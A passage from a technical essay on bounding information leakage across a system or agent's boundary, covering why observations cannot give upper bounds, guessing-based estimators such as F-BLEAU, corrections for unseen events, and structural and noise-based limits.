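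This ceiling hardly affects attempts to show that leakage across a boundary exceeds a limit of 0.01 bits, but it does affect attempts to prove that an agent's entire memory is leaking. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the result to a family of measures that replace the logarithm with other functions. For one of these, based on total variation, the ceiling excludes almost nothing, because the measure can never exceed 1 and the ceiling is less than a millionth below 1 after 1,000 observations.

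### Leaks that haven't happened yet

To show that an agent meets a limit, we need an upper bound on leakage, and observations alone can't provide one. Suppose an agent has a million-bit state, and at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing all of it and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaks 1,000 bits per step on average, but someone who watches for 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of seeing no leak. If the leak were ten times rarer and the state ten times larger, the average would be the same, but the chance of missing the leak would be 90%.

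Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, gives an even simpler example with two programs:

```
P:  y = 0
Q:  if x == 42 then y = 1 else y = 0
```

Suppose program P never leaks and program Q reveals only whether the secret is 42, so Q's min-capacity is 1 bit. With a 32-bit secret chosen at random, an observer would need about four billion runs on average to tell the two apart. Boreale shows that no method can reliably estimate the number of possible outputs, even roughly, for every program and every input distribution. If the inputs are uniform, an estimate is possible but takes about as much work as trying every input.

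We can put an upper bound on mutual information if we already know that the agent's state is small. Suppose the state has only 64 bits, and an outside detector has stayed silent for a million independent steps under unchanging conditions. With 95% confidence, the detector signals at an average rate of at most about three times per million steps. Even if every signal revealed the complete state, the average leakage would be at most about 0.00025 bits per step. For the million-bit agent, the same silence would only limit the average leakage to about 3 bits per step.

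Min-capacity gives the strongest guarantee but is the hardest to bound in this way, because it gives the rarest states as much weight as the most common. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) proves that data can give a reliable estimate only if we know a minimum probability for every state that can occur. The number of observations needed is roughly inversely proportional to that minimum, so if some states might be a thousand times rarer than we assumed, we need about a thousand times as much data.

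### Estimating leakage by guessing

Estimates without a guarantee can still be useful. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) describes a tool that estimates min-entropy leakage by trying to guess secrets. The analyst runs the system many times and records each secret with its output. For a new output, the tool finds the most similar recorded output and guesses that output's secret. The share of correct guesses estimates the chance V(X|Y), from which min-entropy leakage follows.

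The older approach counts how often each secret occurs with each output, so it doesn't work for outputs that haven't appeared before. Looking for similar outputs avoids this problem if similar outputs usually come from the same secret, as they often do with response times or electrical signals. The tool also relies on the system not changing during the test and on the analyst drawing secrets from the correct prior.

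Cherubin and colleagues tested the methods on artificial systems with known leakage and recorded how many examples each method needed to get close to the true value.

| System | Counting | Nearest output | Vote among several near outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise, 10,000 outputs | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| The same with more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| Random table, 100 outputs | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
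| "Spiky", 10,000 outputs | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

The first row shows a hundredfold improvement. In the last row, neighbouring outputs always come from different secrets, as they would if the secret were whether the output is odd or even. The output reveals this secret completely, but for some sample sizes the vote among near outputs did worse than random guessing, so a full 1-bit leak would have looked like no leak.

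Cherubin and colleagues prove that all three methods reach the right answer for these finite systems with enough data, but no estimator can guarantee how close its estimate is to that answer after a given number of examples. Their tool therefore runs several methods and picks the one whose estimate settles fastest.

If a guesser succeeds, a leak exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out because a better guesser might succeed. These estimates therefore tend to be too low, which can make leakage appear to be within an upper limit when it isn't.

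Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*, try to correct the same tendency in estimates of mutual information. Small samples make unrelated variables look related, so a common method subtracts a correction based on how many different secrets and outputs appeared. With too little data, this correction is far too large. For one of their example programs, which reveals eight bits of a 16-bit secret, it would be well over 100 bits after 1,000 runs.

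Lee and colleagues borrow a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. If many species turned up only once and few turned up twice, the survey probably missed many more. Lee and colleagues treat combinations of secret and output as species, estimate the probabilities of the missing combinations, and include them when calculating the leakage. In their tests, the method tended to overestimate leakage slightly, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods on real software with a vast range of outputs. One version considers only outputs that have appeared at least once, so it would still miss Boreale's program Q if the secret 42 never came up.

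### Limits from structure and physics

A guaranteed upper bound has to come from knowing how the system works. The simplest such bound is a cap on the number of possible messages, which holds even if some rare messages never appear in a test.

For programs, a tool can sometimes find such a cap automatically. Boreale describes a method that tracks which data might be in the cache at each point and lists every sequence of fast and slow memory accesses that could result. The list may also include impossible sequences, so the logarithm of its length may overstate the leakage but is a safe upper bound. This has produced useful bounds for the encryption programs AES and Salsa20. For programs that sort a list, the bound ruled nothing out because it was at least as large as the total information in the list's order, which is about 118 bits for 32 items.

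Tests can show how far below such a bound the true leakage could be. Boreale describes experiments, based on work that Boreale and Paolini published as *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation* (2014), in which the analyst chooses inputs that make rare outputs more frequent. One program had a 32-bit input and a capacity of 25 bits. Half a million ordinary random runs certified 72% of this leakage, with 99.9% confidence, and well-chosen inputs certified 98%. Boreale recommends combining code analysis, which gives upper bounds, with testing, which gives lower ones.

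Physical systems rarely have a short list of possible messages, but noise can limit how many an observer can tell apart. If the outside's influence on a variable has typical size s, and independent noise with a bell-curve distribution has typical size σ, the influence carries at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

bits per independent measurement. This holds for any distribution of the outside states, provided the influence stays within that size.

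A signal with no frequencies above B cycles per second (its bandwidth) provides about 2B independent measurements each second. Suppose a thick wall blocks temperature changes faster than one cycle in 1,000 seconds, and slower changes reach an agent at a hundredth the size of the noise. The agent then receives at most about 4.6 bits a year through the wall. An engineer can check this bound by measuring the wall and the noise, without seeing the rare event that might have carried a message.

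Measuring the noise's average size is not enough to check a leakage bound, because the bound also depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose a variable receives no noise except a kick of 100 units once every 10,000 steps. The noise has a root-mean-square size of 1 unit, but on nearly every step even the faintest influence gets through perfectly. We also need a physical reason to expect a bell curve, such as heat moving vast numbers of molecules independently.

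Each of these limits also covers only one route. The wall's 4.6 bits don't include sound or vibrations through the floor. To certify an agent's whole boundary, someone has to list the possible routes, bound the leakage through each, and justify leaving out any others. Lampson doubted that anyone could complete such a list rigorously. If a test finds more leakage than the bounds allow, either the list is missing a route or one of the bounds is wrong. Finding no leakage doesn't prove that the list is complete.
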